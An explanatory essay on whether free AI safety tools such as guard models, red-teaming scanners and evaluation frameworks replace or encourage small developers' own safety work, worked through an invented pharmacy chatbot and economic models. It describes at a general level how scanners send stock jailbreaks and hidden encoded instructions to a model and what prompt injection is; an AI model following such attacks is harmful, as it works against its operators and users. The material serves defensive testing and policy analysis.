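# Whether free AI safety tools crowd out developers' own safety investment

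## What are off-the-shelf safety tools, and what counts as a developer's own safety work?

Off-the-shelf AI safety tools are ready-made models, programs and documents that developers can use to test or protect an AI system. Many are free to download. Meta, OpenAI and other model makers publish guard models, which are separate models that classify text going into or out of an AI system as allowed or not. NVIDIA and Microsoft publish software for red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it behave harmfully. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, publishes a framework for running evaluations.

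These tools matter most to smaller developers, meaning companies or groups that build, fine-tune or ship an AI system without the safety staff of a frontier laboratory. How much safer their systems become depends partly on how these developers respond to the tools. They may do less of their own testing and policy work because someone else has already done some, which economists call crowding out. Or they may start work they would otherwise never have done, which is crowding in. To tell the two apart, we first need to know which safety work the tools do and which they leave to developers.

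### The work facing one small company

A hypothetical online pharmacy with fifteen employees wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about orders and non-prescription medicines. It downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the maker publishes) and runs it on rented hardware. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) starts with a similar scene, in which a team ships an internal chatbot that works well. The security team then asks whether anyone has tested if it can be jailbroken (talked out of its restrictions), a term the developers have to look up.

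That question concerns only one of the pharmacy's six tasks.

| Task | What free tools do | What the pharmacy still does |
|---|---|---|
| Write a usage policy | Supply templates | Decides what the chatbot may say about its own products |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Classify each message | Hosts the filter, sets thresholds, deals with wrongly blocked customers |
| Red-team | Send stock attacks and score the replies | Chooses targets, checks the scores, repairs the chatbot |
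| Evaluate | Run test sets and tally results | Writes tests about its own products and customers |
| Monitor | Log and sort flagged messages | Reads the log and acts on it |
| Respond to incidents | Offer guidance | Nearly everything |

The pharmacy's own safety investment is the staff time, money and computing it spends on these tasks. This includes the hours an employee spends installing a scanner, reading its output and fixing the chatbot, as well as the rent on the hardware that runs a guard model. The tool itself counts as the investment of the upstream provider, the organisation that supplied it, so downloading it adds almost nothing to the pharmacy's own investment.

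### Filtering: fixed categories or the developer's own policy

A guard model sits between the customer and the chatbot. The pharmacy's server passes each customer message to the guard first. If the guard labels it "unsafe", the server sends back a stock refusal and the message never reaches the chatbot. Otherwise the chatbot drafts a reply, which the server sends to the customer only if the guard passes that too. A developer can use either check alone. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, an input check stops problems early, while an output check lets the chatbot try to answer a bad question safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering cut violations more than output filtering did, but it also produced more refusals. Each check adds delay, though perhaps not much. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* describes a free family of guards for AI agents that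 takes 45 to 57 milliseconds per check in its fast mode.

Llama Guard 4 has 14 fixed hazard categories, 13 of them from a standard list by the industry consortium MLCommons. They include violent crimes, hate, self-harm and false information about elections. The pharmacy can run the model on a single graphics processor without writing a policy, but the categories fit its business badly. One covers specialised medical advice, so the model might flag a correct reply about the daily limit for a painkiller. No category covers promising a refund that the pharmacy does not offer. Eisele (2026), in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, complains more generally that fixed labels cannot adapt to a product's context, since a request that is fine in one setting can be dangerous in another.

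The pharmacy would also have to check the guard's accuracy. On Meta's own English test set, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. If the chatbot sends 10,000 replies a month, 100 of them harmful, a guard with those rates would catch 69, miss 31, and block 1,089 harmless replies. It would probably flag ordinary messages about late parcels far less often than it flagged safe outputs in Meta's test set, but the pharmacy would have to measure that itself. Across seven other languages, the catch rate fell to 43%. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, argues that guardrails need the same scrutiny as the models they protect, in the language and context where people will use them. A pharmacy with Spanish-speaking customers that adopts the free tool would therefore take on the extra work of testing it in Spanish.

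Meta's April 2025 licence is royalty-free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask for separate permission. The licence also makes whoever uses the model solely responsible for deciding whether it is appropriate.

OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, which it released in October 2025 as a research preview under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model takes a written policy and the content to classify, and returns a verdict with its reasoning (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The pharmacy could therefore allow doses printed on the packet and forbid advice on combining medicines, but somebody would have to write that policy. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, it should contain instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and safe content, and four to six short examples near the boundary, with an escalation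 path to a human for ambiguous cases. Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and adding more policies to the same prompt lowered accuracy slightly.

Templates can shorten this job. OpenAI also publishes six ready-made policies on risks to teenagers, and its sample on dangerous activities happens to suit a pharmacy. It allows users to ask where to buy Benadryl, an allergy medicine, but blocks the same question from someone who wants to try a viral overdose challenge. The pharmacy still has to decide whether to sell the product to that customer.

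Developers also have to pay to run these models, although they are free to download. OpenAI does not serve them through its paid interface, so developers must host them. The larger one needs an H100, a data-centre processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. OpenAI acknowledges that the models can be slow and expensive to run at scale, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform them. In some recent launches, OpenAI's internal version of the method, together with related safety reasoning, used up to 16% of total computing.

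The choice between the two designs matters for crowding out. A guard with fixed categories works immediately, even for a developer that has never thought about policy, which makes it easy never to start thinking about it. A guard that needs a policy is useful only once the developer has written or borrowed one. Developers now have many guards to choose from. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba model team, released Qwen3Guard for prompts and responses, and Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* presents a small open-weight classifier that handles images as well as text.

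### Red-teaming, evaluation and what comes after

Filters act on live traffic, while red-teaming programs look for failures before customers find them. The simplest red-teaming program to start is garak, a command-line scanner under the Apache 2.0 licence, which had reached version 0.15.0 by June 2026. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the user names a model and the program by default runs every probe it has, from well-known jailbreak prompts to instructions hidden in odd text encodings. It generates ten replies per prompt, runs detectors over them and prints a failure rate for each probe. Garak therefore performs the attack and the first round of scoring, but it does not fix the failures it finds. Its stock probes also don't cover this pharmacy's medicines, though a programmer can write new ones.

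Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)*, now at version 1.1.0, is intended for security professionals and engineers and requires more expertise. When Microsoft launched it in February 2024, the company described it as an addition to manual red-teaming that automates tasks and flags areas for further investigation, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Releases Red Teaming Tool for Generative AI*. *PyRIT*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, notes the tool's MIT licence and range of multi-turn attacks, but warns that choosing objectives and scorers takes security expertise. Other AI models judge whether an attack succeeded, so the results vary between runs and include false positives that a person must review, and the pharmacy probably employs nobody who could do this work well.

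Promptfoo falls between the two. It tests prompts and whole applications, and can rerun the tests automatically whenever the code changes. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying the company and would keep building the open-source project, which Promptfoo still offers under the MIT licence. The free plan on Promptfoo's price list includes 10,000 red-team probes a month, where each probe is one request to the system under test. Only the paid plans include continuous monitoring, and these terms can change.

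An evaluation measures how often a system behaves well or badly on a defined set of tasks, whereas a red team looks for any way to break it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* provides components for multi-turn conversations, tool use and automated grading, and the institute adds more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The release of 26 September 2026, *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), has an MIT licence and a "beta" label. The pharmacy could run a standard test of harmful requests in an afternoon, but testing whether the chatbot confuses two similarly named cough syrups would need someone who knows the syrups.

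Some tools create extra work for the teams that use them. Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard* (2026) describes a free scanner from Tencent that checks the software running a model for more than 1,600 known security flaws, and also inspects add-on "skills" for AI agents. It wrongly flags between 1.2% and 18.7% of clean skills, depending on which language model judges them. The scanner has no login and holds the access keys of the models it evaluates, so a team must add its own access control. Help Net Security advises treating a clean result as one input, not as a clearance.

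Developers get less free help once the chatbot is live. ROOST, which builds open-source tools for online safety, offers a rules engine called Osprey that can call gpt-oss-safeguard on ambiguous cases and log the verdict, but a person still has to review the results. For one kind of incident, child sexual abuse material, El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports a free image classifier for verified organisations and a guide for developers on detection, review and reporting. In tests on production images, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's alerts as new abuse material. The developer still has to review the alerts and report the real ones, and would also have to contact the customer if the pharmacy's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose.

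### Crowding out, crowding in and the two margins

Crowding out happens when a developer invests less in its own safety work because someone else's is available. Suppose the pharmacy would spend 100 hours a month on safety without any free tools, and a free tool does work that would have taken its staff 40 hours. If the pharmacy keeps spending 100 hours, the chatbot gets the equivalent of 140. If it cuts its own time to 60 hours, the total is back at 100 and crowding out is full. If it cuts to 80, the total is 120 and crowding out is partial. Crowding in happens when the developer invests more in its own safety work because someone else's is available. If the scan turns up problems and the pharmacy raises its own time to 110 hours to fix them, the total is 150.

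It is hard to show that a free tool caused the pharmacy to do less safety work of its own, because nobody observes what the pharmacy would have done without the tool. Comparing with an earlier safety budget isn't always possible either, since a company that launched its first chatbot this year doesn't have one.

Total safety investment depends on how many developers do any safety work (the extensive margin) and how much each of them does (the intensive margin). For example, if 20 out of 100 developers each spend 100 hours a month on safety work, the total is 2,000 hours. Free tools might lead 30 more developers to spend 10 hours each, which adds 300 hours, and the original 20 to cut back to 80 hours each, which removes 400. The total would then fall to 1,900 hours, even though the number of developers doing safety work had risen from 20 to 50. If the newcomers had spent 20 hours each, the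 total would have risen to 2,200.

Average hours of safety work among active developers can fall even when nobody cuts back. If the newcomers each do 10 hours, the average drops from 100 hours to 46. A survey that counted only firms with a safety programme would therefore mistakenly show a steep decline in effort.

### Spending, work and safety

So far we have measured safety work in hours, which are an input. Money spent, work done (the checks, tests and decisions carried out) and safety achieved (less harm from the system) can move in different directions, though they are easily confused.

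In the earlier example, 100 of the pharmacy's 10,000 replies were harmful. If the pharmacy pays a reviewer $4,000 a month to read a random tenth of the replies, the reviewer finds about 10 of the harmful ones. If it then drops the reviewer and spends $1,000 on hardware for Llama Guard, the tool checks every reply and, at the rate Meta measured, catches 69. The pharmacy's spending has fallen by three quarters, which is crowding out by the definition above, but there is little reason to regret it because customers are safer.

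Suppose instead that the 100 bad replies all tell customers, wrongly, that a tablet contains no lactose. The guard has no list of ingredients, so it would pass most or all of them, including the ones the reviewer used to catch. The pharmacy would make the same saving and run the same number of extra checks, but its customers would be worse off. If the pharmacy kept the reviewer and added a weekly garak scan whose reports nobody opened, spending and work would both go up, but safety would not change.

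A fall in a developer's own spending therefore says little about safety until one knows what the money had been buying.

### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that free tools replace the developer's own work. The pharmacy has few staff hours and wants only enough safety to launch. Without garak, an employee might have had to spend a week attacking the chatbot by hand to answer the security question, and might have stumbled on the lactose error while doing so. With garak, an overnight scan answers the question, and the employee spends the week on something else. This is a normal response to a free tool and doesn't require anyone to be careless, but the pharmacy loses product-specific work that garak never did.

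The other hypothesis is that free tools prompt safety work by developers who would otherwise have done none. A team unfamiliar with the term "jailbreak" is unlikely to design its own attacks, but with a free scanner it can make a first attempt in roughly an afternoon. Toolmakers often say they aim to help such teams. NVIDIA's *garak* states the aim of lifting "the LLM security poverty line", and OpenUK's *AI Safety Institute Launches AI Model Safety Testing Tool Platform* (2024) presented Inspect as filling a gap in the testing tools available to developers. These aims are not evidence that the tools have this effect, but the mechanism is plausible. An employee can show a manager a list of failures when asking for time to fix them, and a guard that needs a policy may prompt the company to discuss its policy for the first time.

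Both could be right about different developers, with established testers cutting back while newcomers begin. Some developers in either group might also take more risk because they feel protected. The replacement hypothesis predicts that developers who would have tested anyway will do less of their own work. The other predicts that more developers will test at all, and that they will do more work once they have started. Download counts cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses. The Hugging Face page for Llama Guard 4 showed about 155,000 downloads in one month in mid-2026, but a download counts the same whether the developer has just let its only tester go or just hired its first.

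## When does theory say a free tool will replace a developer's own effort?

Economists call a free tool a substitute for a developer's own work if more of the tool makes the developer's next hour of work less valuable, and a complement if it makes that hour more valuable. A developer that weighs costs against benefits will work less when it receives a substitute and more when it receives a complement. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (2016), a mathematical study of people contributing to a shared good, defines the terms the same way, by whether one person's extra effort lowers or raises what neighbours gain from adding their own.

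To put this in symbols, let S(e, g) be the value to the developer of the harm it avoids with effort e and a tool of quality g, and let C(e) be the cost of the effort. The developer keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. If the tool then improves slightly, effort changes by

de/dg = S_eg / (C″ − S_ee)

The numerator, S_eg, is the cross-derivative, or how much the payoff to extra effort changes as the tool improves. The denominator is positive as long as extra effort eventually stops being worth its cost, so the sign of S_eg determines whether effort rises or falls.

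### A filter that works on its own

Suppose a chatbot would fail 100 times a month with no protection, and each failure costs its developer one unit of money. (The numbers are invented, here and in the variations that follow.) A free filter stops a share g of the failures, and the developer's own checks stop a share e of those that get past it. The checks cost 100e², so each further improvement costs more than the last. The developer picks the e that minimises its total bill:

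100(1 − g)(1 − e) + 100e²

The developer chooses effort e = (1 − g)/2, where g is the share of failures that the free filter catches. Without the filter, the developer stops half of 100 failures, so 50 remain. With a filter that catches 60%, it cuts its effort from 0.5 to 0.2, and 32 failures remain. If it had kept its effort at 0.5, only 20 would have remained. Crowding out therefore leaves in place 12 of the 30 failures that the filter could have removed.

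The developer gains by cutting its spending on checks from 25 units to 4, because it saves 21 units and the 12 extra failures cost it only 12.

The cross-derivative in this example is −100, so the filter and the checks are substitutes. Independent layers of defence generally are. Engineers like such layers because a failure has to get through all of them, but each layer also leaves fewer failures for the next one to catch. A check that stops half the failures that reach it prevents 50 when it works alone and 20 behind the filter.

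Weak filters are especially ineffective. Once the developer has cut back its own effort, 50(1 − g²) failures remain, where g is the share the filter catches. A filter that catches a tenth of failures therefore lowers the total only from 50 to 49.5, and almost all of the gain goes to the developer as savings.

With a different cost curve, a weak filter can even make the chatbot less safe. Suppose the checks cost 100(2e/3 + e²/3), so that each improvement costs only slightly more than the last. The developer still chooses 0.5 without a filter. With a filter that catches 20%, it cuts its effort to 0.2 and failures rise from 50 to 64, but its total bill falls from about 92 to 79. A filter that catches 60% would cut its effort to zero and leave 40 failures, fewer than with no filter. In a related result, *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) finds that when organisations assign several employees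 to a task any one of them could do, the added backup can make the system less reliable because people rely on each other.

These calculations also assume that the developer knows how good the filter is. If a developer with the original cost curve expects the filter to catch 69% of failures, as Llama Guard 4 does in English, it will set its effort at 0.155. If its customers write in other languages and the filter catches only 43%, 48 failures will remain, only slightly fewer than the 50 without the filter. If the developer had measured the true rate, it would have put in more effort and 41 would remain.

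### A filter that needs work

Now suppose the filter does nothing until someone tunes and tests it. Let g be the share of failures it could catch at its best, and e the share of that potential the developer achieves. The bill becomes

100(1 − ge) + 100e²

and the best choice is e = g/2. The cross-derivative is now +100. Without a filter there is nothing to tune, so effort is zero and all 100 failures remain. With a filter that could catch 60%, the developer raises its effort to 0.3, and 82 failures remain. If the filter's potential then rises to 90%, effort climbs to 0.45 and the number of failures caught goes from 18 to about 40. A filter that is half as good again more than doubles the catch, because the developer has put more work into it.

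The chatbot is still far from safe. Crowding in means only that a developer increases its effort, and it may be starting from a very low level.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses city walls to describe three ways two parties' efforts can combine. If safety depends on the sum of their efforts, each party cuts its own by exactly as much as the other adds. If it depends on the weakest link, like the lowest point of a wall, each party matches the other's effort up to the most it would ever want to provide. If it depends on the best shot, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters, only one party builds.

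In the weakest-link case, crowding in can stop once the developer is fixing as many faults as it thinks worthwhile. Suppose a pharmacy's staff find four faults a month in its chatbot by hand and fix all four. A free scanner then finds thirty. If the pharmacy thinks it worthwhile to fix up to twelve a month, it will increase its repairs from four to twelve, but a better scanner that finds sixty will not lead it to fix any more.

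A free tool's effect can also depend on how vulnerable the developer is to begin with. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of data, given the chance v that an attack would succeed if it spent nothing more. They found that how the best level of spending responds to a change in v depends on a cross-derivative, as above. They didn't study free tools, but we can treat a free tool as lowering v.

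Gordon and Loeb analyzed two families of curves relating security spending to the chance of a breach. The following figures apply their formulas to a potential loss of $400,000, using one of their values for the productivity of that spending. If a free tool lowers v, the chance of a breach with no added spending, from 0.8 to 0.5, the result depends on the family. In the family where the chance of a breach rises in proportion to v, the company cuts its own spending from about $79,000 to $41,000. In the other family, very exposed data are so expensive to protect that the company spends nothing when v is 0.8, but it spends about $47,000 when v is 0.5. If a second tool then lowers v to 0.3, spending drops to about $31,000. A free tool could therefore lead a developer to start spending on a system that had been too expensive to protect, while a further improvement leads the same developer to cut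 back.

Insurance theory also suggests that free tools may not affect all safety work in the same direction. Ehrlich and Becker found in 1972 that buying insurance replaces measures that make a loss smaller but can complement measures that make a loss less likely (cited in Courbage, 2001, *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*). Bourgeon and Picard later showed that even measures that make losses smaller can complement insurance, for instance when the insurer's mark-up is high and the measures do little to reduce the largest losses.

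### Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells several competing firms access to a language model. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm then decides how much safety work of its own to add, and finally how much to sell.

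Tsoy measures safety investment in data points collected for safety training. If the provider collects n points and a firm collects k, the firm's effective safety is

k + n^ρ

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general data transfer to the firm's own task. (An n of 1 stands for the model as it was before any extra safety work.) The firm then chooses k to minimise

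Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β + λk

The first term is the cost of accidents. It grows with the penalty for unsafe behaviour, b, and with the sensitivity of the firm's profit to its costs, A. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents decline as data accumulate. The second term is the cost of the firm's own data, at λ per point.

The firm adds data until one more point would save exactly λ in accident costs. This happens at a particular total, k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), which does not depend on n. The firm supplies whatever the provider has not. Tsoy's Proposition 5.1 gives its choice as

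k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

The next table illustrates the formula for a firm with a target of 1,000 points and a ρ of 0.5. These values do not come from Tsoy.

| Provider's points (n) | Their worth to the firm (n^0.5) | Firm's own points (k*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 90,000 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The firm has no reason to stop short of 1,000 points, because below that target another data point saves more than it costs. The total therefore never falls below the target, and each effective point the provider adds saves the firm from collecting one. The two companies receive the benefit as money, and the provider can go from 1 point to a million without making the firm's chatbot any safer. Once the firm's own effort reaches zero, anything more the provider adds raises the total.

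The two kinds of data are substitutes because accident costs fall more slowly as the total, k + n^ρ, grows, so the thousandth point prevents less harm than the hundredth. Adding them together would not be enough to make them substitutes, since one more point from the firm always adds one to the total, whatever the provider has done. Tsoy shows in an appendix that, as long as the two efforts are added together, the firm responds the same way under any smooth loss curve that falls and gradually flattens, so the one-for-one result doesn't depend on the particular formula for accidents. The standard economic model of private giving to public goods produces one-for-one crowding out for much the same reason.

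Another appendix allows each firm to have its own target. A firm that sells less has a lower target, other things being equal, because it gains less from reducing accidents. Suppose that one firm aims for 1,000 points and another for 200, and the provider's work is worth 300 to both. The larger firm cuts its own work back to 700 and ends up no safer. The smaller one stops its own work, but its total still rises from 200 to 300. In this model, the developers that a free contribution makes safer are the ones that give up their own work entirely. In a survey of staff hours, they would look like the worst cases of crowding out.

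A tool can also make the developer's own work cheaper, which lowers λ and raises the target. If β is 1 and the price of a data point falls to a quarter of what it was, the target doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. A firm that gets almost no help from upstream then does about twice as much work but spends about half as much money, so anyone looking only at its budget could mistake this for crowding out.

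### How far the assumptions hold

Perfect substitution is the hardest of Tsoy's assumptions to accept for safety tools. In Tsoy's model, enough general data can replace all of a firm's own data, but general examples will not teach a guard model which of a pharmacy's tablets contain lactose. One of Tsoy's extensions helps by giving each safety property its own curve. If the provider improves only the handling of abusive language, the firm cuts its own work on that but not on ingredients.

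That extension applies only if the firm can separate the two kinds of work. A week of manual attacks is harder to divide this way, because it might turn up the lactose error by accident.

The sum also describes training data better than it describes filters. A guard model is a separate layer, so the multiplying formula from the earlier example suits it better. In that formula, adding a weak filter can leave the system less safe than before. Tsoy's result that the total never falls may therefore not hold for guard models, depending on how the layers combine and how the developer's costs rise.

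The provider in the model charges for its product, whereas the tools at issue here are mostly free. In Tsoy's approximation, the fee does not change the firm's choice of k, so a firm would respond to the same upstream work in the same way if it were free. The fee does matter for the provider, which invests in safety because safer models earn higher fees. A provider with no bargaining power would add nothing beyond the baseline. The model therefore cannot explain why Meta and NVIDIA give safety tools away, or predict whether they will keep improving them.

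Tsoy's model is a reasonable guide to a pharmacy's chatbot but a poor one to a frontier laboratory. It leaves out catastrophic risk and covers only everyday errors that decline as data accumulate. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, because a company facing one would not simply weigh average costs against average benefits. In Tsoy's approximation, each firm also chooses its safety work without regard to what its rivals choose. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) belongs to a different line of work, on laboratories racing each other under a common risk of disaster, where one laboratory's choices affect the danger to all the others.

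Firms in the model also bear the losses from their accidents, through lost reputation or penalties, but many real developers bear only part of those losses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. One of its examples is the victim of a fake intimate image, who is not the developer's customer. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) similarly distinguishes between the losses a company suffers from a breach and the losses the breach imposes on others.

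In Tsoy's formula, a firm that bears less of the harm has a lower b and so a lower target. If β is again 1 and the firm from the table bears only a quarter of the harm it did before, its target falls from 1,000 points to 500, and it stops its own work once the provider reaches 250,000 points instead of a million. If the provider still goes on to a million points, it doubles the firm's total, whereas it added nothing when the firm bore more of the harm. Free tools may therefore do the most good where developers have the weakest reasons to protect people, even though the tools completely crowd out the developers' own work. Tsoy finds that an enforced safety floor raises investment, but Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that weak rules aimed only at downstream developers can reduce safety.

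Nobody seems to have estimated the target for real developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that its concern about underinvestment rested on economic principles and evidence from other fields. It added that damage to a company's reputation could counter this underinvestment over the long run.

Tsoy's model and Gordon and Loeb's also assume that a developer can buy a very small amount of safety at a very small cost. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that no investment would take place if the fixed cost were large enough. A team that must first learn what a jailbreak is faces such a cost, so neither model covers newcomers whom a free tool might prompt to start investing in safety.

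### Which tasks fit which case

The sorting of a developer's tasks below is inferred mostly from how the tools work. Most tasks include some work that a free tool replaces and some that it makes more worthwhile.

A guard comes closest to substituting for a developer's own effort when it filters fixed categories of harm that the developer would otherwise pay someone to look for. The pharmacy's reviewer has less to find once Llama Guard has removed threats and hate speech. But the guard also creates work the pharmacy would not otherwise have, such as setting its threshold and dealing with customers it wrongly blocks. The pharmacy could spend less time reading replies and more time tuning the guard, and its total hours might hardly change.

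A free tool can affect the two stages of red-teaming, finding faults and repairing them, differently. A scanner such as garak replaces the hours an employee would have spent typing well-known jailbreaks, so it could crowd out that effort almost one for one. But finding and repairing faults are complements, because a list of faults protects nobody until someone acts on it. The scanner should therefore increase repair work on the faults the developer thinks are worth fixing. For a team with a skilled tester, a program like PyRIT mainly lowers the cost of each attack. Tsoy's formula would then predict more testing, possibly on a smaller budget.

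Standard evaluations look like Varian's best-shot case. If the UK AI Security Institute publishes a good test of whether a model helps with harmful requests, a small developer gains little from writing a worse one. It will probably drop its own test and use the public one, which then fully crowds out that work with little loss. But there is no public test of whether a developer's chatbot confuses two cough syrups. The institute's Inspect framework makes such a test easier to build and run, so it should encourage developers who know what they want to test more than those who haven't thought of the question.

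A developer can use a fixed-category guard without doing any policy work. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the tool and the developer's policy work are close to pure complements, because a capable model adds little when its instructions are vague. A policy template complicates this by replacing some of the drafting. The pharmacy might adopt OpenAI's sample on dangerous activities and use the afternoon it saves to decide how the chatbot should answer a customer who asks to buy four packets of painkillers. It might also adopt the sample unchanged and never discuss that question.

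## Can free tools start safety work that would not otherwise happen?

In the models of Tsoy and of Gordon and Loeb, a company can buy safety in very small amounts. A team that has never red-teamed anything can't, because it has to pay for several things before it gets its first useful result. These are fixed costs, which are about the same whether the team tests for a day or a year. If they exceed what the team expects to gain from testing, it won't test at all, however cheap each extra hour would be. A free tool that removes enough of the fixed cost could therefore take a developer from no safety work to a fair amount at once.

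### What a first exercise costs

To red-team its chatbot without any outside tool, the pharmacy would need a list of harms to look for, called a harm taxonomy. Without one, its staff would test whatever came to mind, probably insults and swearing, and might never think of privacy. They would also need several versions of the prompts for each harm, since the chatbot might refuse one by luck and fail on another. They would need a scoring method, a rule for what counts as a failure that they could apply consistently to hundreds of replies. Somebody would also have to know how to do all this, which for a company of fifteen means hiring a consultant or taking a programmer off other work.

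A free scanner from 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, covers much of that list. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, it comes with 179 probes (ready-made tests) in 35 families of vulnerability, which serve as both a taxonomy and a stock of prompts. Six more probes come from Mozilla's bug bounty, which pays researchers to report new weaknesses, and an open-source library scores the replies to those six. Mozilla built the scanner on garak and added a graphical interface, scheduled scans and reports, which should help teams uncomfortable with garak's command line. The pharmacy still has to supply any tests about its own medicines and someone who understands the reports.

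A small cut in the fixed cost of testing may have no effect. The invented chatbot fails 100 times a month without protection, and each failure costs its developer one unit. Without a fixed cost, the developer's best choice was to spend 25 units on checks that stop 50 failures, for a net gain of 25. If testing also has a fixed cost equivalent to 40 units a month, the developer would lose 15 by testing, so it does nothing and all 100 failures remain. A free scanner that cuts the fixed cost to 30 changes nothing. One that cuts it to 15 makes testing worthwhile, and the developer goes from no checks to stopping half the failures.

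A free filter can undo this. If the same developer also installs a guard model that catches 60% of failures, the net gain from its own checks drops from 25 units to 4, which no longer covers the fixed cost of 15, so it never starts testing. Customers are better off, because they encounter 40 failures a month instead of the 50 they would encounter with the scanner alone, but nobody at the company is looking for the failures that the guard misses. A researcher who studied one free tool at a time would miss this interaction.

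Free tools also have some start-up costs. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report that safety tools often duplicate each other and don't work together, which adds development time and makes them more expensive to use. Companies that rent a closed model have less of this problem, because most closed models come with some safeguards. If a newcomer already has a dozen scanners to choose from, another may make the choice harder without making testing cheaper.

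### What a team learns from a scan

Fixed costs help explain whether a developer starts testing. Whether it carries on depends partly on what it learns from the first scan.

Before a scan, the pharmacy doesn't know which failures its chatbot has, so it can't tell whether another week of testing would be worth the money. Suppose a scan shows that the chatbot resists well-known jailbreaks but sometimes repeats misleading health claims. An employee now has a reason to write tests about the products the pharmacy sells, and working examples to copy. In that respect the scan complements the employee's own work.

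But the employee has to be able to interpret the results. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that Kimi K2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 100% on a garak test for quack medicine. The test consisted of a single reply. A second AVID (2026) record covers prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions its operator did not intend. The same model passed that test 227 times out of 256, or 88.7%. Someone with a little training in statistics would see that one reply reveals almost nothing about the model's safety on medicine, but a beginner might conclude that the model is perfectly safe there and weaker on injected instructions.

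Free tools are less likely to start new safety work in the least experienced teams, because a team with nobody who can interpret a score may file it and do nothing more. A team with one competent tester can use the same score to decide what to try next. Free tools could therefore widen the gap between these teams.

Teams that use a scanner might also learn less about how their chatbot behaves than if they had spent a week attacking it by hand, but teams that would otherwise have done nothing benefit even from a shallow understanding.

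### Adding the newcomers to the total

To see when newcomers make up for cuts by established testers, suppose that 20 of 100 developers each spend 10 staff-weeks a year on safety and the other 80 spend none. (These numbers are invented too.) A free tool saves the 20 some work, and they cut back to 7 weeks each. It also reduces the work needed to get started enough that 40 of the others begin spending 2 weeks each.

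| Developers | Number | Weeks each, before | Weeks each, after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established testers | 20 | 10 | 7 | 200 | 140 |
| Newcomers | 40 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 80 |
| Still inactive | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | | | 200 | 220 |

The total rises by a tenth, while the average among active developers falls from 10 weeks to about 3.7, since 60 developers now account for 220 weeks. The general rule is that developers' total own safety investment rises when

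newcomers × weeks each newcomer spends > established testers × weeks each one cuts

In the example, newcomers add 80 weeks of testing and established testers cut 60, so the total rises. The total would stay at 200 weeks if the 40 newcomers each spent 1.5 weeks instead of 2, or if only 30 newcomers each spent 2 weeks. It would also stay at 200 if the established testers cut back to 6 weeks each, because that would remove 80 weeks.

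In this example, whether the free tool raises or lowers effort in the long run depends on what newcomers learn in the first year. They may spend most of their two weeks on installation and a first round of repairs. If they then leave the scanner running and give it half a week a year, the total in the second year falls to 160 weeks, well below the starting total. If the first scan instead gives each of them 4 weeks of work, the total rises to 300.

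A staff-week of testing also improves safety more at some developers than at others. A newcomer probably finds glaring faults in its first two weeks, while an established tester finds subtler ones in its last three, so the net effect on safety may be better than the totals suggest. It could also be worse if the established testers have most of the customers. If each of them serves 100,000 people and each newcomer serves 5,000, the cuts affect 2 million people and the new work covers 200,000.

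Nobody seems to have measured the quantities in this rule for real AI developers.

### The toolmakers' case

People who release free tools expect them to bring in newcomers. Mozilla argues that many companies run AI in production without clearly knowing where they are exposed, and that not all of them have a red team or time for adversarial testing. It offers these companies free assessments, which it says take a few minutes to set up.

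François and colleagues make a broader case in a paper that came out of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024 with more than 45 researchers and practitioners. They argue that where regulation is unsettled, fear for its reputation is often a company's main reason to adopt safety measures, and that making technical safeguards easier to adopt can be a powerful tool alongside regulation. This fits the fixed-cost argument well, since a company with a modest reason to test will do so only if starting costs little.

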